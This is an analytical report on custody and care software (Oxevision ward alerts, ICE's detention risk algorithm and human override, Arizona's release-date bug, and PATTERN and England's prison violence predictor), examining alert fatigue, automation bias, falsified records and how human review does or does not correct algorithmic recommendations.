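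The inquest did not settle whether this is what happened. The jury concluded that Alderman died by misadventure. The Basildon Standard's *Rochford mental health unit failed daughter says mum* reports that the jury did not explore the wider circumstances, so there is no public jury finding about what the system signalled or how staff responded. The Lampard Inquiry is considering her death and may say more.

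#### How common the problem was

These cases do not show how often staff ignored alerts, but other witnesses described staff muting alerts or turning down their volume, which suggests that the problem was not confined to one shift. The inquiry also heard in October 2026 that five patients monitored by Oxevision at the Essex trust had died by suicide or unexpectedly over two years, according to EconoTimes' *Families Urge Essex Deaths Inquiry to Recommend Oxevision Suspension* (2026). That figure does not show whether the system contributed to the deaths.

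The three-minute limit may help to explain it. Most showers last longer than that, so a patient who is well will trigger an alert nearly every time she showers. On a ward of 20 patients who each shower once a day, that makes nearly 20 alerts a day, not counting long visits to the toilet. The alerts are accurate, but hardly any concern an emergency. After repeatedly interrupting patients who were only showering, a nurse may well reset the next alert from her desk without going to check.

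The Essex trust, EPUT, has changed how resets work. In its reply to the coroner, the trust says that the sound and the coloured tile now return every three minutes after a reset, while the timer keeps running (EPUT, 2026). It does not say when it made this change, so it is unclear whether staff had to reset Hart's alert once or several times.

Repeating the alert also has a drawback. If staff reset it from the office each time, a ten-minute shower will now set it off three times. The repeats are useful if they lead staff to go and knock at the first alert, but if there are too few staff to do that, the repeats only add noise to the ward.

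### When the screen replaces the check

Hart's care seems to have suffered from both alert fatigue and automation bias. Somebody dismissed the alert about her, and the jury also found that staff were carrying out most observations through Oxevision, except for patients who needed closer watching. According to INQUEST (2023), a charity that supports bereaved families, this broke the trust's policy, most of the ward's staff said they had no training in the system, and senior managers were apparently unaware of the practice.

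Policies are clear that cameras must not replace checks. EPUT told the coroner that Oxevision "does not alter or diminish" clinicians' responsibilities. Managers in North East London told staff much the same when they first installed the system.

A trust's reasons for buying such a system can conflict with its instructions to staff. NSUN notes that promoters claim the system can reduce the pressure on staff by letting them monitor patients remotely. The failed forecast of savings at Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys showed that a trust can hope to cut hours of observation even while its policy tells nurses to carry on as before. Remote monitoring seems unlikely to save much time on observations if nurses still make every visit.

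Nurses on a short-staffed ward face this conflict every hour. Looking into 20 bedrooms for 30 seconds each takes ten minutes, but looking at 20 tiles on a screen takes a few seconds. If staff have more checks than they can make in person, they can use the screen to fill in the form on time without visiting each room.

The form's value then depends on what staff have to record on it. Jill Archibald, a consultant nurse on an acute ward in Cumbria that uses this kind of monitoring, wrote an expert report for the Lampard Inquiry and considered 14 deaths, including those of Elise, Hart and Alderman. In her evidence (Lampard Inquiry, 2026), she distinguished observation, which records where a patient was at a particular time, from engagement, which reveals how she is and has to suit her. For example, a nurse should help a patient who is not eating to eat, and comfort one who is distressed.

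A camera can supply much of what Archibald calls observation, but none of the engagement. If a ward's form requires only a time and a place, a nurse can complete it from the office without anyone noticing. On Hart's ward, nurses in charge signed off observation sheets as appropriate even though the sheets recorded no therapeutic engagement. To find out whether staff are relying on the screen, managers could start by reading what staff write down.

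Other deaths suggest that the problem was not limited to one ward. Democracy for Sale's *Is it safe?* reports on Michael Nolan, a 63-year-old patient who died in Basildon two days before staff found Hart's condition had become irreversible. The jury at his inquest heard that staff had used Oxevision in place of physical observations, and it found their training on the system inadequate.

*A long wait for answers*, the law firm Ison Harrison's account of another inquest, says that Nicholas Markham died after many hours overnight without a physical check, which raised concerns about staff using Oxevision in place of face-to-face observations. The account focuses on his family's concerns and does not show that a physical check would have saved him.

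In March 2023, a patient died in a safety room at St Charles Hospital in London. The CQC found that staff had not sufficiently engaged with or monitored the patient and had relied on Oxevision, which was switched off at the time. The trust dismissed three people and said it had never intended the technology to replace care from staff. A more accurate camera would not have helped this patient, because staff were relying on monitoring that was not happening.

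Elise's death is weaker evidence of over-reliance. The tablets were offline, nobody was watching the monitor, and staff wrote false entries without using the cameras. Her ward would have been dangerously short of staff even without Oxevision. The stored images helped expose the false entries, which the trust's own investigation had missed even though it had access to the timings. Hart's death is much stronger evidence, because the jury found that staff were using the system for most observations and that their handling of its alerts contributed to her being left alone.

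### Software that sets the number of staff

Whether staff can answer an alert depends on how many are on duty, and software increasingly helps to decide that number. EPUT told the coroner that it now uses the Mental Health Optimal Staffing Tool. Nurses score how ill and dependent their patients are, and the tool multiplies the scores to calculate how many full-time staff the ward needs. This could have helped O'Donnell, who told the inquest that his budget was always overspent because the unit was underfunded. Senior managers would find a number from an official tool harder to dismiss than a complaint, but a trust can still decide that it cannot afford that many staff.

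The best-known dispute in elder care concerns Brookdale, a large American chain of assisted-living homes. In April 2024 *The Washington Post* reported that the company had set staffing with a system called Service Alignment, which drew on timings of carers' tasks, such as making beds. Managers complained that the system did not account for what looking after frail people involves and left them without enough staff. Residents and families have also sued Brookdale, alleging that its homes were too short-staffed to provide the care they had paid for. The company has denied the claims. The lawsuits and complaints do not prove that the software caused any particular injury, and homes that set their rosters by hand can also be short-staffed.

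The complaint is plausible, though, because small errors in such a calculation add up. Suppose a home has 40 residents and the software allows 90 minutes of care a day for each, or 60 hours in total. If each resident really needs 105 minutes, that total is ten hours a day too low, which is more than an eight-hour shift.

Planning staff numbers from averages causes another problem at night. Two carers may be able to do all the work between midnight and 6 am, but if one resident needs both of them to lift her, nobody is free when a sensor detects that another has fallen. Timing the tasks accurately would not reveal this danger, because it comes from residents needing help at the same time.

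A home that installs monitoring and staffing software together could also overestimate the benefit of each. If the monitor appears to reduce the need for rounds, the home may enter fewer minutes for them, and the staffing software will then produce a smaller roster. That leaves fewer carers to answer the alerts, even though nobody decided to replace carers with sensors. Someone would have to include the time that alerts take in the staffing calculation, which would have added two hours and 45 minutes a day in the South Australian homes.

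### When a predictable response is a fault of the system

Suppliers and some custodians can blame these failures on staffing, training and dishonesty rather than on the technology. Lionel Tarassenko, who founded the company behind Oxevision, told Democracy for Sale there was no evidence that "appropriate use" of the system had contributed to the death of any inpatient. The Essex trust said it used the technology to complement its staff's care and observations.

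This defence has considerable merit. In Hart's case, Oxevision worked as it was set up to, and she might have lived if someone had gone to her bathroom when it raised the alert. The jury in Elise's case blamed poor staffing and false records. South Australia's health minister, Chris Picton, blamed a "botched" rollout, and PwC thought those running the project had underestimated how long it takes to prepare such a system for a care home.

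But Tarassenko's statement covers only "appropriate" use. A nurse who resets an alert without checking the patient is not using the system appropriately, so the statement would remain true however many patients died after such resets. If most wards use a product inappropriately under ordinary conditions, a hospital needs to know how safe the product is when used that way.

Accident investigators often ask whether another competent person in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, replacing or retraining the individual is unlikely to prevent the next accident. The South Australian staff clearly pass this test, because workers at two different homes fell behind on alerts that were nearly all false, and training could not have given them enough time to keep up. The person assigned to make 66 observations an hour on Elise's ward also passes, at least for the missed checks.

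An impossible workload explains why someone would be tempted to write that a patient was in the lounge, but it does not excuse the false entry. Staff who cannot complete a check can leave the box empty, and many nurses would. The false entry also hid the shortage from anyone who might have fixed it. EPUT says it can discipline staff for false records and refer them to their professional regulators. But a trust will get more false entries if it punishes staff for gaps in the record while giving them too many checks to complete.

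The person who reset Hart's alert is harder to judge, because nobody knows who it was or why they did it. If ordinary showers set off most bathroom alerts on that ward, many competent nurses would have been tempted to do the same. But policy still required someone to go in person, and Hart had known risks and had not been physically checked for well over an hour. The person who reset the alert could therefore be at fault even if the system was too.

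"The system" also includes the alert time limits and staffing levels that the custodian sets, as well as the product. The custodian is therefore mainly responsible for a three-minute limit that produces too many alerts and for a shift with too few people to answer them. The supplier is responsible for how easily someone can dismiss an alert, and for warning customers about habits it sees on many wards. It is better placed than any single hospital to notice that staff commonly reset alerts from the office.

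Managers may be surprised the first time staff mute an alert or falsify a check, but they bear more responsibility if it happens again. Elise died in April 2021, and Hart died under the same trust's care 15 months later, again after false entries in her observation records. Hayes wrote that the trust had been on notice since 2021 that staff must have falsified Elise's logs. The trust replied, correctly, that Hayes had named the wrong hospital for the second death, but this didn't affect her point because the trust ran both hospitals.

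By 2026 the trust had added audits, random checks at handover and a limit of three patients per member of staff for one level of observation on its wards for children and young people. These measures address workload as well as individual behaviour, so they are more promising than a reminder to keep the sound on. But Hayes heard evidence at Elise's inquest, four years after her death, that staff were still missing observations. The trust acknowledged this and said it was "often down to human error".

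## Do human reviewers correct a detention algorithm?

Institutions that use software to make decisions about people in custody usually promise that a person has the final say, and the EU's AI Act requires that people be able to override high-risk systems. The power to override protects detainees only if reviewers are willing to use it, and US immigration detention offers an unusually good test of whether they are. On 5 June 2017, US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) stopped its software from recommending release. Officers could still overrule the software, but the share of people they released fell by about half.

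### How the Risk Classification Assessment worked

ICE piloted the RCA in its Baltimore and Washington offices in 2012 and used it nationwide from early 2013. Reformers hoped the tool would reduce detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to abscond. ICE was soon using the RCA to guide decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

ICE kept the scoring method secret until Evans and Koulish published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). When they requested the documents in 2014, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, replied that it had no records of how the program measured risk. They sued and eventually received more than 1,700 pages, none of which showed what evidence the designers had used to choose the points.

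An assessment had six steps:

1. An officer interviewed the person and recorded any "special vulnerability".
2. The program checked whether the law required detention, for example because of certain criminal convictions.
3. It scored the person's danger to the public, mostly from criminal records.
4. It scored the risk that the person would abscond, mostly from the interview.
5. It combined these results into a recommendation.
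6. The officer agreed or disagreed, and a supervisor made the final decision.

The danger score rose with the seriousness of a person's offences, and older convictions usually counted for less. Some accusations counted heavily even without a conviction. An arrest for drink-driving or domestic violence added seven points, as did an officer's belief that someone belonged to a gang. The flight-risk score fell by two points if the person had an American spouse or child and by one if they had a lawyer, and it rose by two if they had no stable address.

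For people ICE could legally release, the first national version combined the two scores as follows. "Bond" is money a person pays to leave detention and can lose by failing to appear.

| Flight risk | Low danger (0 to 4) | Medium danger (5 to 11) | High danger (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (−5 or less) | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
| Medium (−4 to 1) | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, bond possible |
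| High (2 or more) | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible | Detain, bond possible |

Suppose ICE arrested a man who lived with his American wife, had been at the same address for two years and had a valid identity document. The program took three points off his flight score for his wife and one each for the address and the document, which gave him −5, a low flight risk. If his only offence was a recent traffic conviction, worth two danger points, the program recommended release. If his identity document had expired, he scored −4 instead, and a supervisor had to decide.

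The danger level also depended on where ICE set the thresholds. If police had arrested the same man for drink-driving, he would have had nine danger points, which would have made him a medium danger in 2013. In January 2014 ICE lowered the threshold for high danger from 12 points to nine, so the same nine points would have made him a high danger.

The list of special vulnerabilities included serious illness, disability, pregnancy, sole care of a child and past torture. At first, the program did not recommend detention for anyone with one of these unless the law required it or the person had returned after deportation. It recommended release if both risks were low and otherwise left the decision to a supervisor. This part of the RCA came closest to a duty of care because it could keep people out of a place likely to harm them. But this protection relied on an officer noticing that someone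 was ill, or a frightened person saying so shortly after arrest.

The supervisor's screen showed the risk levels and the recommendation, and supervisors could choose whether to open the individual factors behind them. They had to write a justification only if they rejected the recommendation. The program ignored conditions in the person's home country, time spent lawfully in the United States and whether the person had a legal claim to stay, all of which a careful supervisor could consider.

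Supervisors also needed to catch legal errors. Evans and Koulish found that the program classified some people facing deportation over domestic violence as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had not required detention for those charges. ICE then told them in its paperwork that they could not ask a judge to review their detention.

### How bond and release disappeared

ICE removed both of its detention algorithm's options for letting people out. The algorithm stopped recommending bond in about February 2015, under President Obama, and release in about June 2017, under President Trump, according to a court declaration filed by the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU, 2020).

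| Period | What the program could recommend |
|---|---|
| 2013 to February 2015 | Release, detention with bond, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor |
| February 2015 to June 2017 | Release, detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor |
| From June 2017 | Detention without bond, or referral to a supervisor |

The 2015 version also dropped nearly all the flight-risk factors and relied on when a person had entered the country. The man's wife and steady address would no longer have helped him much. Evans and Koulish argue that the score had stopped measuring flight risk and instead reflected the government's priority of deporting recent arrivals.

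Above the Law (2018), relaying a Reuters investigation, reported that an ICE spokesman confirmed the agency had removed the release recommendation in 2017 and pointed out that staff could override the program. Staff override is the usual safeguard, and the spokesman's point implies that the software change should not have mattered much.

### Hausman's study of the 2017 change

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, tested whether the software change mattered by using ICE's records to compare its decisions before and after 5 June 2017. This method, called a regression discontinuity in time, assumes that people ICE arrested just before the change were much like those it arrested just after. A gradual shift in policy or in the kinds of people arrested would show up as a slope in the release rate, while an effect of the software change would show up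 as a sudden drop on that date.

Officers released about 10% of people, either outright or on bond, before the change and about 5% afterwards. This means that about 50 more people stayed in detention for every 1,000 decisions.

Hausman found that officers rejected the program's advice only slightly more often once it was recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Officers who were making up their own minds would have started rejecting it much more often. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release, which cancelled some of the corrections those officers had made.

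The result doesn't seem to be explained by automation bias, or trusting the program too much, because ICE officers often disagreed with it. Before the change, they overrode well over half of its recommendations to release people but virtually none of its recommendations to detain them. Hausman contrasts this with a study of judges in criminal cases, who overrode 12% of release recommendations and more than half of detention recommendations.

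Removing the release recommendation could halve releases even if officers mostly rejected it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the program recommends release for 120 people in every 1,000, and officers follow this advice for only 50 of them. Another 50 people are released after referral to a supervisor. If the program stops recommending release and officers almost never go against a recommendation to detain, the first 50 stay locked up, and releases fall from 100 to about 50. On this account, officers treated the recommendation as permission to release people they would not have released on their own initiative.

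The study is strong evidence that giving a person the final decision did not protect detainees from a change in the software. It does not show why officers went along with the change. Some may have trusted the program, some may have wanted to detain people anyway, and some may have taken the new settings as an instruction from their managers. Hausman suggests that officers' lack of independence could explain why they so rarely overrode recommendations to detain. Unlike judges, they answer to supervisors who can reverse their decisions.

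The study has other limits. ICE cut referrals to supervisors by two-thirds at the same time, so the drop reflects several changes, not just the missing word "release". Hausman could not separate the effects of the new flight-risk scores and the new recommendations. The data contained no demographic information, so he could not tell whether some nationalities or racial groups fared worse. The drop alone also does not show that the additional detentions were mistakes. Showing that would require knowing how many of those people would have absconded or hurt anyone if ICE had released them.

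Hausman's figures imply that the change raised the share of people ICE detained from about 90% to about 95%, which halved an already small chance of release. That effect is much smaller than the one Above the Law reported when it claimed that the change caused detentions to triple in 2017.

### Low-risk people in New York

The strongest evidence that the additional detentions were often unnecessary comes from New York, where ICE's own risk levels show whom it considered safe to release. The Intercept reports an analysis by the NYCLU and the Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, of the program's recommendations for people it had rated low risk. The program recommended detention without bond for 53% of them from 2013 to June 2017, and for 97% from then until September 2019. After 2017, the New York office departed from the program's recommendations less than 1% of the time.

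According to the two organisations' lawsuit, immigration judges granted bond to about 40% of the ICE detainees who reached them. The comparison with the officers' figure of less than 1% is imperfect, because the judges' figure does not appear to cover only low-risk people, and people who get a hearing may have better cases than those who do not. But the gap is too large to dismiss. Judges work outside ICE's chain of command and can hear evidence from the detainee. ICE gave detainees no way to submit evidence before its first decision and did not tell them their risk levels.

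Review by a judge does correct detention decisions, but slowly. According to the lawsuit, people waited weeks or even months for a hearing, during which they could lose their jobs or homes. Evans and Koulish note that detainees had to request a review, often without a lawyer, and that the judges did not see the program's results either. A judge could therefore release a woman without learning that ICE's own software had rated her low risk.

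People with special vulnerabilities fared little better. Nationally, ICE recorded a vulnerability for only 6% of the people it assessed and still detained most of them (Koulish and Evans, 2021, *Punishing with Impunity*). DHS's own figures, which Evans and Koulish cite, show that it detained 63% of vulnerable people whom the law did not require it to hold. In New York, about 85% of vulnerable people were in detention without bond by 2019, though this includes some whose detention was mandatory (Koulish and Evans, 2020, *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*).

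In the lawsuit, *Velesaca v. Decker*, Alvin Hellerstein, a federal judge in Manhattan, issued a preliminary injunction in 2020 ordering ICE's New York office to stop applying a no-release policy and to assess people individually. The injunction rested on what the detainees were likely to prove, not on a full trial, but the court accepted that thousands of separately signed decisions could amount to a single policy.

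### The reply that the software only recorded policy

A defender of ICE could say that this criticism wrongly blames the software, because officers knew the Trump administration wanted more detention and would have detained the same people with paper forms. On this view, ICE updated the software to match its policy, just as a company updates its expenses form when its rules change.

There is good evidence for part of this reply. Koulish and Evans found that New York officers had started departing from the program's recommendations in February 2017, four months before the software changed. In this respect ICE adjusted the algorithm to fit its officers. Under President Obama, ICE had also changed the scoring partly to reduce how often supervisors overrode it. *The Human Factor*, a study of 1.4 million cases and 19 versions of the program between 2012 and 2016, also describes officers and the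 algorithm changing in response to each other over time.

But the sudden drop Hausman reported is hard to reconcile with the claim that the software only recorded decisions. If officers had already been detaining everyone they wanted to detain, changing the form would have had no effect. The software helped carry out the policy, even if the policy came first.

The reply also undermines human review, the safeguard it is meant to defend. If officers follow policy whatever the program recommends, they cannot correct a bad policy built into the program. ICE contradicts itself if it says that officers were free to override the software but bound to follow the policy it contained.

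This is more serious because ICE was not free to adopt any policy it chose. When the law does not require detention, the regulations call for a case-by-case decision based on danger and flight risk. A memo telling officers to release nobody would have openly contradicted that rule, and a lawyer could have challenged it in court right away. Changing the software had much the same effect, but every file still looked as though someone had considered the individual.

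The file of a woman whom ICE arrested in July 2017 shows that the program rated her danger and flight risk as low but recommended detention. An officer and a supervisor both agreed. No answer she gave in the interview could have led the program to recommend release. At most, it could have referred her case to a supervisor.

This let managers use the RCA to issue orders that looked like individual assessments. They did not have to persuade thousands of officers or put an unpopular instruction in writing, and each officer could honestly say that the decision followed the proper procedure. Hausman calls this kind of change "nontransparent" and suggests that agencies should make it openly, as they should with any other policy.

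Even a conscientious supervisor would have found this difficult to detect, because a recommendation to detain could mean that the person was dangerous or only that the program had no other option to recommend. A reviewer can check by asking which facts about the person would have changed the recommendation. If none would have, the recommendation reflects a policy rather than an assessment of that person, and the reviewer should judge whether the policy is sound.

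Unlike a verbal instruction, the software left evidence. ICE logged the recommendation and the decision in each case, so researchers could later find the date when the options disappeared and measure what followed. But they needed public records requests and lawsuits to get the data, and by then many of the people concerned had long since been deported or released.

### What ICE uses in 2026

No reliable public information shows whether ICE still uses the RCA to make custody decisions in 2026 or, if it does, what the program can recommend. In a December 2024 letter published by the Office of Rep. Grijalva (2024), members of Congress described the RCA as still in use. They relied on information from immigrant advocacy groups and wrote before the second Trump administration began.

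ICE has retired a better-known program, the Hurricane Score, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The score covered people whom ICE supervised outside detention, so its retirement does not settle what happens inside. According to DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory*, a machine learning model rated each person's risk of absconding from 1 to 5, and officers considered the score when deciding how closely to monitor someone. People could not appeal the score.

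The Hurricane Score's defenders, like the RCA's, pointed to human review as the safeguard. Eric Hysen, then DHS's chief AI officer, wrote that the score did not make decisions and was only "used to inform human decision-making" (Fortune, 2024). But Mackler (2026), in *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, points out that the model factored in how intensively ICE was already monitoring a person. Someone under closer supervision therefore looked riskier, which could justify even closer supervision. An officer could have broken this loop only by knowing about it and discounting the score.

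Human review also affects how much the public finds out. Federal rules require extra safeguards, such as impact assessments and a way to appeal, when a system's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) describes how DHS avoids these requirements by saying that a person reviews the output before acting. In January 2026, FedScoop counted 46 active DHS systems that the department had presumed to be high-impact and then decided were not.

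ICE officers rejected most of the RCA's release recommendations, so Froude goes a little too far in arguing that reviewers cannot act independently of an output they have seen. But an agency should not be allowed to assume that its reviewers are independent. It could test them by showing some reviewers the file with the recommendation and others only the file, then comparing their decisions. If seeing the recommendation changes many decisions, the agency should treat the recommendation as a principal basis for them, even if a reviewer signs the form.

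DHS's inventory is also an unreliable record of which AI tools exist. Mackler reports that ICE had about 42 AI tools in May 2024, according to internal records that advocacy groups obtained, when the public list showed only 23. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford concluded in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (October 2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's own minimal standards. So if the list included no custody tool, that would not prove that ICE has none.

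Individual risk scores may matter less than they did, because the administration now has a "mandatory detention" policy. *ICE Says It Can Detain Immigrants as Long as It Wants* (Villagran, 2026) reported in September that hundreds of federal judges had ruled against the policy and that the Supreme Court might soon make the final decision. If the law requires detention, officers have no decision for a risk score to inform. The policy is harsher than the RCA, but it is stated openly, so judges can see what they are ruling on.

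Even less is known about the use of AI in detainees' health care. There is no reliable public information on whether ICE uses AI in 2026 to detect illness in its detention centres or to decide who sees a doctor first. KFF's *Deaths and Health Care Issues in ICE Detention Centers* says the agency publishes little or no data on the amount, quality or results of detainees' health care. Without such data, nobody outside ICE could tell whether an AI health tool was helping.

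The need for that information is growing. *From Courthouse Arrests to ‘Re-Detentions,’ ICE’s Tactics Test Legal Limits* (Lartey, 2026) reports that ICE made a record 491,000 arrests in the 2026 fiscal year. The Migration Policy Institute's *ICE’s Fast-Growing Detention Network Faces Scrutiny amid Record Deaths and Alleged Waste* (2026) describes unprecedented levels of detention and a record number of deaths. Seven people died in December 2025, according to a letter to DHS and ICE published by the Senate Judiciary Committee (2026). None of these sources links the deaths to software, but wrongly detaining someone who is seriously ill is more dangerous when the facility cannot care for them.

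### The UK and Greece

The UK's Home Office uses a program called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which people officials should take action against and what they should do. Like the RCA, the program relies on human review as a safeguard, though it is not a detention score. The Home Office says that a person reviews every recommendation. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained and publicised in 2024 show that officials had to explain in writing why they rejected a recommendation but not why they accepted one.

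The RCA had the same imbalance. Requiring a written reason for rejections helps managers find out where the program goes wrong and discourages officials from rejecting advice out of prejudice. But it also makes agreement the quickest way through a pile of cases. If rejecting a recommendation takes five minutes and accepting it takes one click, an official with 40 cases and an hour left has time to reject at most 12. Requiring one sentence of explanation either way would remove most of this pressure and show whether officials had read the file.

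Greece has used AI to watch asylum seekers in its island camps, which new arrivals cannot leave until officials have registered them. One system, Centaur, combines cameras and drones with software that analyses people's movements, and sends video to a control room at the migration ministry in Athens. Another, Hyperion, controls entry and exit using fingerprints and identity cards. An operator in Athens can check whether an alert about a fight looks real, but has to rely on guards on the island to see what is happening and intervene.

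In April 2024 the Greek data protection authority fined the ministry €175,000 and gave it three months to comply with data protection law, but did not ban either system. It found that the ministry had not properly assessed the systems' effects on people's privacy and had not cooperated fully with the investigation. The fine was for these failures, so it doesn't show whether the operators in Athens catch the software's mistakes.

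## What happens when prison software has wrong rules or poor records

An officer who reviews a program's recommendation usually works from the same records as the program. If those records are wrong, or the program still applies a law that has changed, even a careful officer can reach the wrong answer. In February 2021, whistleblowers said that hundreds of people who qualified for release were still in Arizona prisons because ordinary record-keeping software could not apply a new law.

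### Arizona's release credits

In 2019 Arizona made it easier for some people convicted of non-violent offences to earn early release by joining programmes such as school-level classes or treatment for addiction. StateScoop's *Software glitch keeps Arizona inmates eligible for release behind bars* explains that they had earned one day of credit for every six days served, and could now earn three days for every seven. The share of a sentence that someone spends in prison is:

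share served = days served ÷ (days served + days of credit)

This came to 86% under the old rule and 70% under the new one. On a five-year sentence, the difference is about nine months.

The corrections department's software, the Arizona Correctional Information System (ACIS), kept using the old formula. Futurism's *These people are literally trapped* reports that the department launched ACIS in November 2019 despite known faults, and that the system had since had more than 14,000 bugs. Marginal Revolution's *The new version of “throwing away the key”* (2021) quotes KJZZ, the local radio station that broke the story, as reporting that the department had by then spent more than $24 million on ACIS.

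Gizmodo's *Software Bug Keeps Arizona Prisoners Behind Bars* describes staff trying to work out the new release dates by hand. Anyone doing this must first find everyone who qualifies, then calculate each person's credits. The first step is more dangerous, because a prisoner nobody identifies keeps his old release date, and nothing in his file looks wrong.

Whistleblower Network News' *Hundreds of Arizona Inmates Imprisoned Past Their Release Dates According to Whistleblowers* reports that the department confirmed ACIS did not calculate dates under the new law but denied holding anyone past their release date. The 2021 reports do not settle who was right. Staff may have caught every case by hand, or the two sides may have meant different things by "release date". If ACIS still showed someone's old date, he would not be overdue by the department's records, even if the new law entitled him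 to leave months earlier.

The whistleblowers also told KJZZ that two senior officials had known about the fault since 2019, and that staff had been raising it for more than a year. If that is true, it would help a prisoner who sued, because the American test of deliberate indifference depends on what officials actually knew.

The problems also affected discipline. One whistleblower described a disciplinary action that staff had entered by mistake, possibly on the wrong person's record, and could not remove. The man lost his phone calls for 30 days because the software had no way to reverse the entry, even though everyone involved apparently knew it was wrong.

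The department could have found the credit fault before launch with a simple test. A person with a five-year sentence who earns full credit from the first day should serve 42 months. If the software gives 51, it has the wrong rule and will make the same mistake in every similar file.

### PATTERN and time in federal prison

One person's risk score has no correct answer that someone can check with a calculator, as a release date does. Researchers can find errors in risk scores only by comparing the scores of thousands of people with what those people later did.

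The US Federal Bureau of Prisons uses a score called the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN). Congress required such a tool in the First Step Act of 2018. PATTERN estimates how likely someone is to commit crime after leaving federal prison, according to *Predicting Recidivism*, from the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research agency. PATTERN's designers measured reoffending by whether people who had already left were arrested again or returned to federal custody within three years.

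The score affects how soon a person can leave prison. Under the First Step Act, eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days they spend on approved programmes, and people at minimum or low risk earn another five if their risk has not risen over two assessments. Those at minimum or low risk can use their credits to move early to home confinement or a halfway house, or to start supervised release up to a year sooner. People at medium or high risk generally need a warden's approval to use theirs.

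Suppose two men whose risk scores differ by one point each spend 720 days on programmes. If that point puts one man in the low-risk category and the other in medium, the first can earn close to 360 days of credit and use them, while the second earns 240 days but may never be able to use any.

The Justice Department published PATTERN in July 2019. After public comments, it removed two items that people believed made racial disparities worse, and the bureau began using the revised version in January 2020. During the pandemic, officials also used the score to help choose whom to release first. In January 2021, after the bureau had been classifying people with this version for a year, the institute's expert consultants reported discrepancies in some of the measures behind it.

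The consultants produced a corrected version, PATTERN 1.3. The National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.75 to 0.79 for it. AUC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen person who reoffends higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. PATTERN 1.3 therefore ranks between a fifth and a quarter of such pairs in the wrong order. That is respectable for a tool of this type, but it still means many mistakes about individuals.

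The latest official review appears to be the fourth, the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool*, published in August 2024. If so, the department has fallen behind, because the law requires a published review every year. The institute found that PATTERN still predicted reoffending in all five racial and ethnic groups it examined, but that the general recidivism tools overpredicted the risk of Black, Hispanic and Asian men and women relative to White people.

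Both findings can be true, because a tool can rank people well within each group and still set one group's scores too high. Suppose 100 White men and 100 Black men all have the same score, and 50 of the White men reoffend but only 44 of the Black men do. The same score then goes with a lower risk for Black men. Because the bureau applies the same cut-off to both groups, it denies early release to some Black men who are no riskier than White men it releases.

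The true gap could be wider than the review can show. If police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a White man for the same conduct, arrest records overstate how often Black men reoffend. A tool that predicts more arrests of Black men than actually occur would then overestimate their reoffending by even more.

Setting a separate cut-off for each group would correct the overprediction, but American law rarely lets the government treat people differently because of their race. The bureau could instead change the items that cause the difference, as the Justice Department tried to do in 2019. It could also raise the cut-off for everyone, which would let more people of every race use their credits but lead to somewhat more reoffending.

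### England's violence predictor

Critics of PATTERN can cite the US government's own figures, but England's tool for predicting violence inside prison has had much less public testing. Prisons already use it widely.

The Ministry of Justice's *Violence in Prisons Estimator*, an official transparency record from April 2025, describes a tool that takes into account a prisoner's age, history of assaults in custody, and the time since the last assault. Its model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see how much of the estimate comes from age and how much from past violence.

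An estimate of 2 means that similar prisoners were involved in an average of two violent incidents over the following year. That average could come from ten men, nine of whom had no incidents and one of whom had 20. An officer who took the estimate to mean that each man would have two incidents would be wrong about all ten.

The record lists the tool as in live use, and about 2,000 people a month use the application that contains it. Three months later, the UK government announced an "AI violence predictor" with similar inputs. This sounds like the same tool, so the announcement may have renamed something prisons already had. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan for Justice* sets aside 2026 for expanding successful pilots, and the ministry published a progress update in September. It is unclear whether prisons have begun using the estimator for anything new.

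The ministry trained the model on about 45,000 records from 2023 and tested it on older data from 2019. It reports that the model predicts violence significantly better than a prisoner's past assault rate does, but the record gives no accuracy figures, so outsiders can't tell whether the model is better or worse than PATTERN at separating risky people from safe ones. The Prison Reform Trust makes the same complaint about the ministry's bias evaluation, which readers can't check. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Principles to Practice* (2025), officials have also begun testing an ethics framework on the model. The ministry plans a full review of the model every 18 months, and publishing the next one with its figures would answer much of this criticism.

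One of the ministry's fairness tests checks that two prisoners of similar age with similar recorded histories of violence get comparable estimates. A model that uses only age and recorded violence will almost always pass, because the test cannot detect whether officers record violence in the same way for everyone. If two men shove each other in the dinner queue and an officer writes up only the Muslim prisoner, the model will treat the two differently from then on and still pass.

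The Prison Reform Trust notes that minority ethnic and Muslim men are over-represented in English prisons, and even more so in higher security categories. This imbalance grew slightly during a pilot of the prison service's categorisation tool. The service found that the tool did not appear to have caused the increase, but the tool did not reduce the imbalance either. The Trust suspects that the cause may be the information the tool receives, particularly intelligence reports that prisoners cannot effectively challenge.

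The ministry says that prisons record violent incidents to a high standard. This is probably truer of an assault that puts someone in hospital than of a punch in a cell that both men deny. Officers on an understaffed wing may also record less violence because they see less of it. The estimates for prisoners there would then be too low, and managers who use them to allocate staff could leave the wing short again.

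The training data also left out anyone who was in prison for less than 95% of the following year. This makes the yearly count easier to measure, but it excludes people held only for short sentences or a few months' remand. The ministry says it evaluated this choice, and the screen shows staff a warning when an estimate may be less reliable because the prisoner is new. Even so, the tool's stated uses include assessing new arrivals.

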